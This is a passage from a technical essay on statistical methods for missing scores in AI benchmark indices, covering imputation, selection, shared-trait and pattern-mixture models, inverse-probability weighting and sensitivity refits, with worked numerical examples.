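The same question applies to MatrixFormer, a newer method described in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026). MatrixFormer is a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with different structures and patterns of gaps. It predicts a probability distribution for every empty cell in a new table without further training.

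They tested it on four matrices of AI scores. For each group of held-out models, they revealed scores on up to 15 benchmarks and predicted the rest. The comparison method, kernel ridge, predicts from correlations between benchmarks. Errors are in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores:

| Score matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
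| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Merged (nine collections) | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress data | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables and slightly worse on the two dense ones. On the BenchPress data, kernel ridge was about as accurate as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer's error was 23% lower than that, but an error of 0.9 standard deviations is still large. Saha and colleagues used the BenchPress data but did not compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method, so these results do not show which is better.

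They also held out models at random, not by release date, so the results do not cover the empty corner. Their experiments on 42 ordinary data tables are more relevant to withheld scores. MatrixFormer's error was 0.86 when gaps were completely random and 3.44 under censoring, where a value's own size determines whether it is missing. All nine methods had errors above 3 under censoring. The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast because it divides each error by the spread of the hidden values, which is small when they are all at one extreme. Even so, training on tables with non-random gaps did not solve the problem.

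### Why imputed scores are not data

Suppose an analyst fits an index, fills the empty cells with its predictions, and fits it again by least squares. The added cells lie exactly on the fitted curve, so they give no reason to move any ability, difficulty or slope. The imputed scores Ŷ are a function of the visible ones, and therefore

```
p(θ | Y_obs, Ŷ) = p(θ | Y_obs)
```

The software treats every cell as a measurement, including the imputed ones. If a benchmark has real scores from ten models, its slope and the models' abilities are known, and the logits scatter by 0.4 around the curve, then the standard error of its difficulty is 0.4/√10, or 0.13. Adding 30 imputed scores, which lie exactly on the curve, halves the estimated scatter to 0.2 and reduces the standard error to 0.2/√40, or 0.03. In general, imputation multiplies the standard error by roughly the share of cells that hold real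 scores. In a table with a fill rate of 23%, the error bars would be less than a quarter of their proper width.

Predictions from a different low-rank model do change the estimates, but they add that model's assumptions rather than new evidence. In the four-model example, BenchPress gives model 1 a score of 24% on Y. Treating this as a real result for a model of ability 0 implies that Y has a difficulty of 1.2, when the true value is 3. Refitting with both this score and the real ones would give estimates in between, making the new benchmarks look too easy and the trend too flat.

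Filling in missing scores does little damage when few are missing. *Coresets Before Score Sets* used a neural network to fill most of the 4% of answers missing from its table, then treated the result as complete. An index builder whose table is mostly empty cannot do the same.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty by filling the table several times. For each copy, the analyst draws a plausible set of abilities, difficulties and slopes from the fitted model, then draws the missing scores around the resulting curves, including their usual scatter. The analyst fits the index to each completed copy and combines the results with a rule from Donald Rubin:

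```
pooled estimate  Q̄ = average of the M estimates
total variance   T = W + (1 + 1/M) · B
```

W is the average squared standard error within the copies. B is the variance of the estimates between copies, which measures how much the answer changes when the values filled in for the missing scores change.

Suppose five completed tables give ability trends of 0.50, 0.58, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.53 units a year, each with a standard error of 0.03. The pooled estimate is 0.55. W is 0.03², or 0.0009, and B is 0.00195, so

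```
T = 0.0009 + 1.2 × 0.00195 = 0.0032
```

The pooled standard error is 0.057, nearly twice that of any single filled-in table. Because there are only five filled-in tables, the 95% interval should use a t distribution, here with about eight degrees of freedom, which gives a range of 0.42 to 0.68. An analyst who filled the table once and got 0.55 would have reported 0.49 to 0.61.

The rule works only if the draws vary as much as they should. A common shortcut keeps the best-fitting slopes in every copy and adds random scatter to the scores. In the block case above, the old model would then score close to 12% in every copy, although the data may be equally compatible with 2%, so B would be too small. Each copy needs its own slope for the new benchmark, shared by all the missing scores on that benchmark, because an error in the slope affects them all together.

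If the same model both imputes the missing scores and estimates the index, the pooled result from many imputed copies of the matrix will converge on the estimate from the observed scores alone. A Bayesian index such as Epoch AI's already averages over the possible values of the missing scores, so multiple imputation would only add computation and random error. Imputation also doesn't correct for withheld results if its model assumes that the gaps are ignorable.

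### When outside information helps

Imputation can improve an index when it uses evidence that the index leaves out, which might include general knowledge about the models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from a model's other results and five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. Some of that improvement may come from published scores that GPT-5.5 had memorized, which would not help in cells where no score exists.

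Question-level results are a better source. Suppose 50 of a new benchmark's 200 questions come from an older test, and the old model's answers to them are public. In the block case, equal slopes implied a score of 12% on the new benchmark and a doubled slope implied 2%. If the old model got six of the 50 questions right, its logit would be about −2, with a standard error of 0.44. A model that scores 2% would almost never get six right, so this result would largely rule out the doubled slope.

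The analyst should enter this result as a 50-question run with its own standard error, not as a full score. The result is usable only if the 50 questions are about as hard as the other 150. Benchmark developers who reuse old questions in a harder benchmark may well have kept the ones models found easiest, which would make the old model's score too high.

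## Modelling which cells get filled

Imputation does not use the table R, which records whether each cell holds a score. R is complete and may contain information about the missing scores, so several methods treat it as data. These methods can correct for selective publication, which an ordinary fit can't, but only if the analyst assumes something about how testers and developers choose which cells to fill. They also provide no evidence about cells that nobody could have filled.

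### Selection models

A selection model splits the joint distribution into a model of the scores and a model of which scores appear:

```
p(Y, R | θ, φ) = p(Y | θ) · p(R | Y, φ)
```

The first factor is the usual item response model. The second could be a logistic equation. Let z_mb be the logit of model m's score on benchmark b, and g_mb the number of years between their release dates:

```
logit P(R_mb = 1) = γ₀ + γ₁·C_m + γ₂·D_b + γ₃·g_mb + γ₄·z_mb
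```

If evaluators prefer strong models, γ₁ is positive. If they mostly run current benchmarks on current models, γ₃ is negative. The last coefficient, γ₄, measures selection on the score itself. If γ₄ is 1, each extra logit of score makes the odds that the cell is filled 2.7 times as high. If γ₄ is 0, the gaps can be ignored in a fit that estimates a free ability for every model.

For each empty cell, the likelihood averages over the scores that could have been there:

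```
filled cell:  p(z | θ) · P(R = 1 | z)
empty cell:   ∫ p(z | θ) · P(R = 0 | z) dz
```

A selection model can correct the estimated difficulty in the earlier example of withheld scores. Developers there publish only scores of at least 20%, and each score falls 10 points above or below the expected score. Suppose they test eight models of ability 0 on a benchmark with slope 1, and publish a score of 22% for four of them and nothing for the other four. A fit that ignores the gaps estimates a difficulty of 1.3. A selection model with the right cutoff and scatter gives an expected score of 12%, because half of the models would then score 22% and the other half 2%, which is below the cutoff. An expected score of 32% would not fit the gaps, because every model would then score 22% or 42% and all eight scores would be published. The estimated difficulty is therefore 2.0, which is correct.

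This correction depends on the assumed scatter. The analyst can observe a scatter of 10 points among stronger models that score around 50%, but has to assume its size near the cutoff, because the scores that would show it are missing. If the scatter shrinks towards zero in the way Epoch AI assumes, the same published 22% implies an expected score of about 15% and a difficulty of 1.7.

The logistic equation also merges two decisions: whether to run a test and, if it is run, whether to publish the result. If γ₄ is positive and the date term is too weak, the fit will treat a recent flagship's empty cells on old, easy benchmarks as signs of poor performance, although nobody bothered to run those tests. A better model has separate equations for running the test and publishing the score, but R alone doesn't show which step left a cell empty.

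#### Heckman's version

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model in the 1970s. A standard application is wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. For benchmark scores, the model is

```
score:      z_mb = α_b(C_m − D_b) + e
selection:  the cell is filled if v_mb + u > 0
```

Here v_mb combines the predictors of whether a cell is filled, such as the date gap. The errors e and u follow a joint bell curve with standard deviations s and 1 and correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, cells with unexpectedly high scores are more likely to be filled, and the visible scores are too high on average:

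```
average z in filled cells = α_b(C_m − D_b) + ρ · s · λ(v_mb)
λ(v) = (normal density at v) / (normal cumulative probability at v)
```

With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the visible scores average 0.02 logits above the curve where 95% of cells are filled, 0.16 where half are filled and 0.41 where 5% are filled. At slope 1, a gap of 0.41 logits becomes an error of 0.41 in ability, which equals about nine months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

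In the two-step version, the analyst first uses R to estimate v for each cell, then adds λ(v) to the score equation as another predictor. The coefficient on λ measures whether scores are unusually high where few cells are filled. But those parts of the table also tend to have unusual combinations of ability and difficulty. λ is nearly linear in v, falling from 2.37 to 1.53 to 0.80 as the fill probability rises from 2% to 16% to 50%. If ability, difficulty and dates are the only predictors of v, the correction is therefore hard to distinguish from a change in the benchmark's slope or difficulty. Only the slight curvature of λ separates them, and that curvature comes from the assumed normal distribution.

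A more reliable correction needs a variable that affects whether a cell is filled but is otherwise unrelated to the score. The price of a run probably doesn't qualify, because models that reason for longer cost more to run and often score higher. Free computing credits that arrive in only some months would be better, provided that the evaluator's choice of models doesn't change at the same time.

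#### Identification without a bell curve

Sadinle and Reiter (2016), in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*, assume conditional independence instead of a particular distribution. Whether a value is missing may depend on other values, even missing ones, but not on the value itself, given all the other values and which of them are missing. This assumption identifies the joint distribution without specifying its shape.

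For benchmarks, the assumption allows a developer's decision to publish a result on Y to depend on its result on Z, but not also on its score on Y. That excludes the most worrying behaviour, in which a developer withholds a score because it is low. The assumption also doesn't create overlap. If no old model has a score on Y, the data can't show how old models' scores on Y relate to their other scores.

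### Shared-trait models

In a shared-trait model, a second latent trait determines how likely each row's cells are to be filled. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, developed this approach and applied it to data from a medical disability scale. In school testing, the second trait is usually a pupil's tendency to skip questions. For a score matrix, it is easier to define it as a model's tendency to get tested:

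```
expected score:       σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))
chance of a score:    σ(ξ_m − δ_b)
```

Here ξ_m is the model's tendency to get tested and δ_b measures how rarely testers run the benchmark. The analyst usually assumes that ability C and ξ follow a bivariate normal distribution and estimates their correlation. A model's number of filled cells then becomes evidence about its ability. If the correlation is 0.6, a model whose ξ is one standard deviation above average has an expected ability 0.6 standard deviations above average before the analyst considers its scores.

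This may help with obscure small models, which have few scores and tend to be weak. It works badly for a flagship model in its first week. With only three scores so far, the flagship looks like an obscure model, so the fit lowers its estimated ability.

A single testing trait also fits the diagonal pattern of gaps poorly. Köhler, Pohl and Carstensen list a one-dimensional missing propensity among the usual assumptions of these models. It implies that if one AI model is more likely than another to have a score on WinoGrande, it is also more likely to have one on FrontierMath. But a 2022 model is probably more likely than a 2026 model to have a WinoGrande score and less likely to have a FrontierMath score. One remedy is to add the date gap to the second equation, much as *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, by Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, includes background variables in the model of missingness.

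Even with dates, the model assumes that once ability and the testing trait are known, the score itself has no effect on whether the cell is filled. So it can represent a developer that publishes little about its weak models, but not one that publishes most results and removes the embarrassing ones.

### Omitted answers in school tests

School testers have tried these methods on skipped questions for years. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared models of the omissions with ignoring skipped questions or scoring them as wrong, the two usual treatments in international studies. Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found in simulations that treating non-ignorable gaps as ignorable significantly increased estimation errors, and that modelling the gaps largely solved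 the problem.

The results depend on why answers are missing. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, simulated 3,000 pupils taking a 32-item test under the Rasch model, with 500 repetitions of each condition in their first simulation. They then compared all three treatments. The table gives the error in the pupils' average ability, in logits, when about 30% of answers were missing:

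| Which answers were missing | Scored as wrong | Ignored | Shared-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all answers, at random | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 60% of wrong answers and no right ones | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Depended on a trait correlated with ability | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The shared-trait model was unbiased when its assumptions held, but in that case ignoring the missing answers caused little harm. When answers were more likely to be missing because they were wrong, the model removed at most 3% of the bias. Scoring missing answers as wrong worked only when all of them were wrong.

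Inflated odds explain most of the errors in the "Ignored" column. Hiding 60% of the wrong answers leaves 40%, so the visible odds of a right answer are 2.5 times the true odds. That adds ln 2.5, or 0.92 logits, to every pupil's apparent performance on every item. In the second row, the odds rise by a factor of 0.85/0.55, which adds 0.44 logits.

Because the shift was the same for every item, it changed only the estimated average ability, and the relative difficulties remained correct. A uniform shift wouldn't matter for an AI index, whose zero is arbitrary, but a shift in only some benchmarks would. Suppose one evaluator leaves crashed runs out of its percentages, and 60% of failures on its benchmark are crashes. At slope 1, that benchmark would look 0.92 units easier than the others, equivalent to about 20 months of progress.

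#### A warning sign, not a diagnosis

The shared-trait model can still help detect that answers are not missing at random. In the condition with 60% of wrong answers missing, it estimated a correlation of −0.92 between ability and the tendency to skip questions. When answers were missing completely at random, the estimate was zero. An analyst who finds a strong correlation could look into the benchmark's reporting practices.

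Fitting the model doesn't identify what caused the gaps. Pohl and Becker used the values it had estimated from one data set to generate a second, in which a tendency to skip questions caused the gaps. The model fitted both sets well, and the differences between the three ways of handling the gaps were similar in both. Yet ignoring the gaps gave an error of 0.96 in the first set and 0.04 in the second.

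Pohl, Graefe and Rose (2014), in *Dealing With Omitted and Not-Reached Items in Competence Tests*, found that pupils' general tendency to omit items was correlated with ability. Even so, ignoring the gaps was sufficient, and modelling that tendency was unnecessary. A simulation based on complete cases supported this conclusion. But close agreement between the two methods in real data is weak evidence on its own, because both can be wrong by nearly the same amount.

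Pohl and Becker found similar agreement in data from PISA, an international school survey. They analysed one mathematics booklet taken by 2,616 Italian pupils, who omitted 11.7% of the answers. They estimated average ability at 0.167 when they ignored the omissions, 0.145 with the shared-trait model and −0.052 when they scored omissions as wrong. The correlation between ability and omission was −0.61, so the omissions were probably not ignorable, but they couldn't tell from the analysis which mechanism caused them.

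Scoring a missing answer as wrong is easier to justify in school tests than in most score matrices. As *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* explains, pupils are supposed to do their best on every item, so a tester can argue that an unreached item deserves no credit. Large surveys often estimate item difficulties from the observed answers alone, then score unreached items as zero when estimating pupils' abilities. The same argument could apply to an AI agent that runs out of time halfway through a benchmark, but not to a model that nobody tested.

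### Hidden wrong answers in simulated AI benchmarks

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* simulates non-random gaps for AI evaluation. The default table has 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, with abilities drawn from a bell curve and slopes between 0.5 and 1. The simulation deletes every wrong answer to a randomly chosen set of questions and leaves all answers to the others in place. It repeats each design 50 times.

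The paper's own algorithm, cBMM, still ranked abilities and slopes well and estimated the underlying model-by-question scores accurately. The package mirt returned no estimates, even when the gaps were less severe. The package py-irt ran but was substantially less accurate than the other methods across the paper's simulations.

cBMM is a form of joint estimation, so it fits only the visible answers and doesn't model R. It can rank the models because the untouched questions contain plenty of information. If the simulation masked half of the questions, each model would still have complete answers to about 500. That is enough to estimate its ability with a standard error of roughly 0.13, when abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

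The difficulty of the masked questions is much harder to estimate. Every visible answer to them is right, so the likelihood keeps rising as their estimated difficulty falls, and any finite estimate depends partly on the starting values, the stopping rule or a prior. An analyst who knew which questions had been masked could recover the full table, because each empty cell in those columns is a wrong answer.

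When nobody runs a new benchmark on old models, their right and wrong answers are both missing, so an empty cell is no evidence of whether the model would have answered correctly. The only links between old and new models are the few benchmarks that both have taken. In the simulation, by contrast, strong and weak models both have answers to all the untouched questions. The simulation's success is therefore evidence that joint estimation can rank models despite some hidden failures, but not that it can link models from different generations.

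In the paper's simulation of answers missing at random, gaps become gradually more common towards later rows and columns. This pattern is closer to an empty corner, but when half of all answers are missing, a cell in the emptiest corner still has about a 27% chance of being filled. The order of rows and columns is also unrelated to ability or difficulty, so strong and weak models are equally likely to lose answers. cBMM recovered the parameters about as well as its main competitors in this test, which included no block without scores and no difference in ability between generations.

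### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model splits the joint distribution in the opposite order:

```
p(Y, R) = p(R) · p(Y | R)
```

The analyst groups models by which cells are filled and describes the scores in each group. With dozens of benchmarks, almost every model may have its own pattern of filled cells, so the groups have to be broader, such as models with and without a score on one benchmark.

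In an earlier example, ten models scored 75% on W, and the five that also had scores on Y averaged 20% there. The data show how many models have a score on Y and how those models performed. They contain nothing about the other five models' scores on Y, so the analyst has to add an assumption:

```
average logit of missing scores = average logit of visible scores + Δ
```

The missing scores also centre on 20% if Δ is 0, but on 5% if Δ is −1.56. The analyst chooses Δ openly and can vary it as a stress test, whereas Heckman's model estimates the correction from the shape of a distribution.

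It can be hard to judge whether a particular Δ is plausible, but the logistic selection equation gives a useful translation. By Bayes' rule,

```
p(z | R = 0) ∝ p(z | R = 1) · exp(−γ₄ · z)
```

If the visible logits follow a bell curve with variance s², the missing ones follow a bell curve with the same variance and a lower mean, and so

```
Δ = −γ₄ · s²
```

If s is 0.4, a Δ of −1.56 requires γ₄ to be about 9.7, so an increase in the score from 20% to 25% multiplies the odds of publication by about 16. That would be extreme for casual selectivity but might be realistic for a developer with a strict cutoff. If s is 1, the same Δ requires that increase to multiply the odds by only 1.6. A large gap between hidden and visible scores is therefore much more plausible when similar models' scores vary widely.

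### Weighting the filled cells

Inverse-probability weighting changes how much each visible score counts. If a cell had a 5% chance of being filled, its score gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20, and so represents itself and 19 similar cells that stayed empty. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used this method to predict ratings of films, songs and coats, where people mostly rate things they chose. For a table with M models and B benchmarks, the weighted error is

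```
(1/MB) · Σ (prediction error in cell mb)² / P_mb,   summed over the filled cells
```

where P_mb is the probability that the cell is filled. A cell appears in the sum with probability P_mb and then counts 1/P_mb times, so on average it counts exactly once. If the probabilities are right and all above zero, the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole table.

Weighting can correct misleading tests of imputation. Schnabel and colleagues built a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. Measured only on the visible ratings, their errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. When each visible rating was weighted by the inverse of its true probability of being revealed, the estimates matched both true errors to three decimal places on average.

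#### When the probability is zero

Weighting fails in the empty corner of a score matrix. Suppose the developers of the two old models in the four-model example had withdrawn them before Y and Z existed. The four cells for those models on Y and Z would have a fill probability of zero and never enter the sum. The other twelve cells would each count once on average, so the weighted error would cover only twelve of the sixteen. No visible score could represent the missing four, because there is no similar cell that somebody might have filled.

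A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cells. It gives a sensible average over the twelve reachable cells but no information about the corner.

The software may not warn the analyst. A logistic regression never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so it might estimate 0.001 for cells in the empty corner. A filled cell there would get a weight of 1,000, but there are none, so the fit looks normal. The analyst needs to use release and withdrawal dates to check separately which combinations were possible.

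Small positive probabilities cause a different problem, because a few scores can dominate the fit. If 95 scores have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 20, the effective number of scores is

```
(Σ weights)² / Σ weights² = 195² / 2,095 = 18
```

One old model tested with an unusual prompt could then distort the result. Schnabel and colleagues note that overestimating small probabilities may be worthwhile, since it can reduce variance more than it increases bias.

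If the item response curve is right and the gaps depend only on dates, weighting an index adds noise without removing any bias. But when the curve is only approximate, weighting gives the best overall fit across all the cells that testers could have filled, instead of favouring the ones they usually fill.

#### Estimating the probabilities

Outside planned experiments, analysts have to estimate the probabilities. One option is a logistic regression on recorded facts about models and benchmarks, but this corrects for withheld scores only if those facts explain the withholding. The alternative is to let the probability depend on the score:

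```
P(filled | score) = P(score | filled) · P(filled) / P(score)
```

Estimating the last term requires a random sample of all scores, including those that would normally be missing, because the visible scores alone don't show how much likelier high scores are to appear than low ones. Suppose 25% of possible cells are filled and 10% of the visible scores are below 20%, but a random sample of runs shows that 40% of all scores are that low. A low score then has a 0.10 × 0.25/0.40 = 6.25% chance of appearing and gets a weight of 16, while a higher score has a 37.5% chance and gets a weight of 2.7.

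Schnabel and colleagues used such a sample for song ratings from Yahoo, training on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen and testing on randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. A method that modelled ratings and gaps jointly did worse than no correction, with an error of 2.18, although another joint model had achieved 1.12 in earlier work. The weighted method had the advantage of using 5% of the random ratings to estimate its probabilities. On ratings of coats, with probabilities estimated from facts about shoppers and products, weighting reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

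Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, estimate each cell's probability of being filled using only R, the matrix of filled-or-empty indicators. They assume that a few patterns, such as groups of users who rate the same kinds of film, explain which cells are filled, and they fit a low-complexity table of probabilities to R. The method doesn't need a random sample or facts about the rows and columns, but it relies on the patterns in R to capture why cells are filled.

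Weighting gave mixed results. On the coat data, it reduced Soft-Impute's squared error from 1.06 to 1.00 but increased that of max-norm completion from 1.17 to 1.47. On film ratings from MovieLens, it reduced the error of a standard factorisation method from 0.90 to 0.85 and left Soft-Impute's almost unchanged. The MovieLens test is less informative because users also chose which test films to rate.

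Ma and Chen acknowledge that their theory does not hold when a cell has no chance of being filled. It also assumes that cells are filled independently, whereas a developer typically publishes a whole table of results at once. The theory's guarantee is also weak for small tables. For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with every fill probability at least 5%, its bound on the error is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible squared error.

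### Real AI benchmark scores

No published work seems to have fitted a selection model to real AI benchmark scores, although obscure attempts may exist. Researchers have usually fitted or imputed scores from the visible cells alone. For example, *Coresets Before Score Sets* trained its imputation network only on observed answers, and for models held out of training it filled the remaining gaps with each model's own average.

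A first attempt at modelling which cells get filled would be most useful for recent models and benchmarks, where developers could have run every test and the main uncertainty is which results they published. Missing scores for old models on new benchmarks need separate treatment, based on common benchmarks or new runs. The best data on publication would come from benchmark organisers who keep the answers secret and grade submissions themselves. They know the scores that developers received but never announced, so they could estimate directly how the chance of publication depends on the score.

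## Testing how far the conclusion depends on the missing scores

Every method for handling missing scores, including selection models, relies on an assumption about those scores. An analyst can't confirm the assumption from the observed scores, but can change it, refit the index and see whether the conclusion changes. It helps to write down beforehand the conclusion being tested, such as "models will reach the threshold in three years", and how large a change would matter. The quickest checks are refits, which take minutes.

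### Refitting with different choices

Ho and colleagues refitted their index on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main fit, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64 across the selections. The interval from the main regression, 0.45 to 0.67, is about as wide, but it measures the scatter of frontier models around the trend line. The total uncertainty includes both this scatter and the variation across benchmark selections.

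The spread across random selections also depends on how many benchmarks each one keeps. If the analyst regards the benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool, and each refit keeps a share f of them, then roughly

```
spread across refits = √((1 − f)/f) × standard error due to the choice of benchmarks
```

When each refit uses half of the benchmarks, the spread of the refits equals the standard error. With 80%, the spread is half the standard error, because any two refits share most of their data. Anthropic used random 80% selections for the error bars of Claude Mythos Preview, so by this reasoning they should be about twice as wide. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports an index value of 161.98 with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. If that interval comes from the same procedure, doubling its width gives about 154 to 176, a range equal to more than a year and a half of progress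 at 13.6 points a year.

#### Why random dropping misses the date pattern

If every benchmark has the same chance of staying in the table, whatever its age, then

```
P(cell filled | date gap, benchmark kept) = P(cell filled | date gap)
```

Old models lack scores on new benchmarks in every refit. If the fit has the wrong slope where these scores are missing, or if developers withheld weak results throughout one period, all 100 trends will be wrong by a similar amount, and their narrow spread will not reveal the error.

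Removing models at random has the same limitation. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) does this to imitate incomplete reporting and compares the resulting rankings with the original. This reasonably tests whether rankings depend on a few models, but developers don't choose at random which scores to report.

Randomly dropping benchmarks can still give some evidence of one kind of bias, because a penalty compresses the trend more when each model has fewer scores. A median well below 0.55 would therefore have been a warning. The actual median of 0.54 is mildly encouraging, although Ho and colleagues don't report the fraction of benchmarks they dropped.

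#### Dropping whole eras

A better test is to remove all the benchmarks from one period. Suppose ten common benchmarks link old models to new ones. The five from 2021 imply an ability gap of 2 units, the five from 2023 imply a gap of 4, and the fit averages these to 3. If the analyst drops two benchmarks at random, the estimate stays between 2.75 and 3.25. Dropping all the 2021 benchmarks moves it to 4, and dropping all the 2023 ones moves it to 2.

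The list of frontier models should stay the same throughout, or the trend may change because different models are in it. The analyst should also check that the remaining table hasn't split into pieces with no models or benchmarks in common. If it has, the dropped era was the only link between generations, which is worth reporting.

Another version estimates each model's ability only from benchmarks that existed before its release. Developers can train for a test that already exists, so if a model looks much stronger in this refit than on later benchmarks, part of its estimated ability may come from such training. The analyst could also give a benchmark separate slopes for models released before and after it, if both groups have enough scores.

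Ho and colleagues changed the data by era once, when they restored the scores from before 2023. The trend fell to 0.42, just below the range of 0.43 to 0.64 from random selection. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 hardly changed, from 1.05 units to 0.99. Most of the fall therefore comes from the earlier models, such as a version of GPT-3 that the fit places only 0.61 units below GPT-4. The refit also covers a longer period, so a cleaner test would remove benchmarks while keeping the models and the period fixed.

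Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and cohorts of models to check its estimate of how sharply its progress had accelerated. It describes the result as relatively stable, but acknowledges in its conclusion that the size of the acceleration varied significantly across changes to the data and method. It doesn't publish the individual refits, so readers can't tell which changes mattered.

Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This shows whether each new model looks like a break in the trend at first, then returns to the trend as more scores arrive. The check is especially useful for an index with date-related gaps, because every frontier model starts with few scores and few benchmarks that match its capability.

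#### Overlap, anchors and the curve

Changing the minimum number of scores required per model shows how much the result depends on models with few scores. Lowering the minimum left most of Ho and colleagues' ability estimates similar but produced more outliers. An analyst fitting a trend should check whether any outliers are frontier models, because one misplaced model near either end of the period can tilt the trend line.

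Changing the anchor, the benchmark that sets the zero and unit, should do little more than relabel the scale. Ho and colleagues tried several anchors, and their estimates changed very little. This is a useful check on the software and the penalty, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the missing scores. Comparisons between anchors should use results that don't depend on the unit, such as the ratio of two growth rates, because fixing a steeper benchmark's slope at 1 stretches the whole scale.

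The shape of the curve matters more, because the fit relies on it where scores are missing. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained the visible scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The two shapes differ most near the limits, where the S-shaped curve predicts a few percent for a weak model and the line predicts zero. Since the visible scores can't be used to choose between them, the analyst should report the trend under both.

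Using a different set of benchmarks is a stronger test than dropping some from the same set. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a similar model to results from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, then refits it on knowledge benchmarks alone and on agentic benchmarks alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, replaces Epoch AI's index with Artificial Analysis's. The estimates for two of its hypotheses keep their signs, although the replacement covers only 55% of the 18,574 papers. Such agreement is more reassuring about the choice of benchmarks than about the missing scores, because a second index may lack scores for the same old models.

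### Erasing cells from a full table

An analyst can measure the effect of the gaps directly in a table that has few of them. They fit the index to the full table, erase cells in the pattern of the real score matrix, refit, and compare the trends. The steps are:

1. In the sparse matrix, estimate how the chance that a cell is filled depends on the dates of the model and the benchmark.
2. Erase cells from the dense table with those probabilities.
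3. Refit with exactly the same penalties, priors and inclusion rules.
4. Erase the same number of cells at random from a fresh copy and refit that too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 100 times, and compare both sets of trends with the full answer.

Step 4 separates the effect of having fewer scores from the effect of where the gaps are. Suppose old and new models differ by 2 units, all of them have taken four benchmarks, and the fit assumes one average ability. With scores as noisy as abilities are spread out, the earlier formula k/(k + s²/τ²) gives the following:

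| Table | Benchmarks that link the groups, per model | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 1.60 |
| A quarter of the cells erased at random | 3 | 1.50 |
| The same number erased, all from old models on two new benchmarks | 2 | 1.33 |

Erasing cells at random lowers the estimate by 0.10 units, while erasing them in the date pattern lowers it by 0.27. An analyst who tried only random erasure would conclude that gaps have little effect on the fit. Even with the full table, the estimate falls short of 2 units, so this test measures only the error that the gaps add, not the error that the fit would make without them.

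#### Which tables are dense enough?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe two earlier analyses of fairly dense tables. One covers 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests. The other, by Ilić and Gignac, covers 591 models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open-weight models on a fixed set of tests. The table in *Coresets Before Score Sets* is about 96% full, but it includes only frontier models, so it can't reproduce a gap of several generations. The complete blocks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own matrix have too few models or too few benchmarks to imitate a chain of links.

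Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* uses a set of 17 benchmarks in which every pair shares at least five models. This set is another possible starting point. Some of its scores are missing, but the analyst could hide the scores of old models on its newer benchmarks and see how far the trend moves.

Dense tables often lack a natural date pattern, because one team ran all the tests at about the same time. The analyst can create one by treating the hardest benchmarks as new and the weakest models as old. This reproduces the empty corner reasonably well but not changes in how developers train their models, so the real error could be larger.

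Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a test close to this design when they held out the newest models in their data, but they measured the error in individual scores. A method can predict individual scores well and still distort the trend, so an analyst using this design should record the error in the trend and in any forecast based on it.

### Shifting the missing scores

Erasing cells shows how gaps affect the results when the hidden scores resemble the visible ones. To test the case where they differ, the analyst fills each empty cell with its predicted score, shifts these predictions by a fixed amount δ on the logit scale, and refits. Statisticians call this δ-adjustment. With multiple imputation, the analyst applies the same shift in every completed table.

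Suppose new models lead models two years older by 2 logits on the half of the benchmarks that both groups have taken. All slopes are 1, so capability rises by 1 logit a year. The old models have no scores on the other half, where the fit predicts the same lead. A threshold lies 3 logits above the new models, so the forecast is that models will reach it in three years.

If the old models' missing scores are really δ lower than predicted, the lead on those benchmarks is 2 + δ. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the lead is 2 + δ/2, and therefore

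```
rate of progress = (2 + δ/2) / 2 = 1 + δ/4
wait             = 3 / (1 + δ/4)
```

With δ = 0.5, the rate rises to 1.125 units a year and the wait falls to 2.7 years. The table shows other values, with their effect on a missing score that the fit put at 10%:

| Missing scores compared with the prediction | A predicted 10% becomes | Units a year | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 logits higher | 20% | 0.80 | 3.8 |
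| 0.5 logits higher | 15% | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| As predicted | 10% | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 logits lower | 6% | 1.13 | 2.7 |
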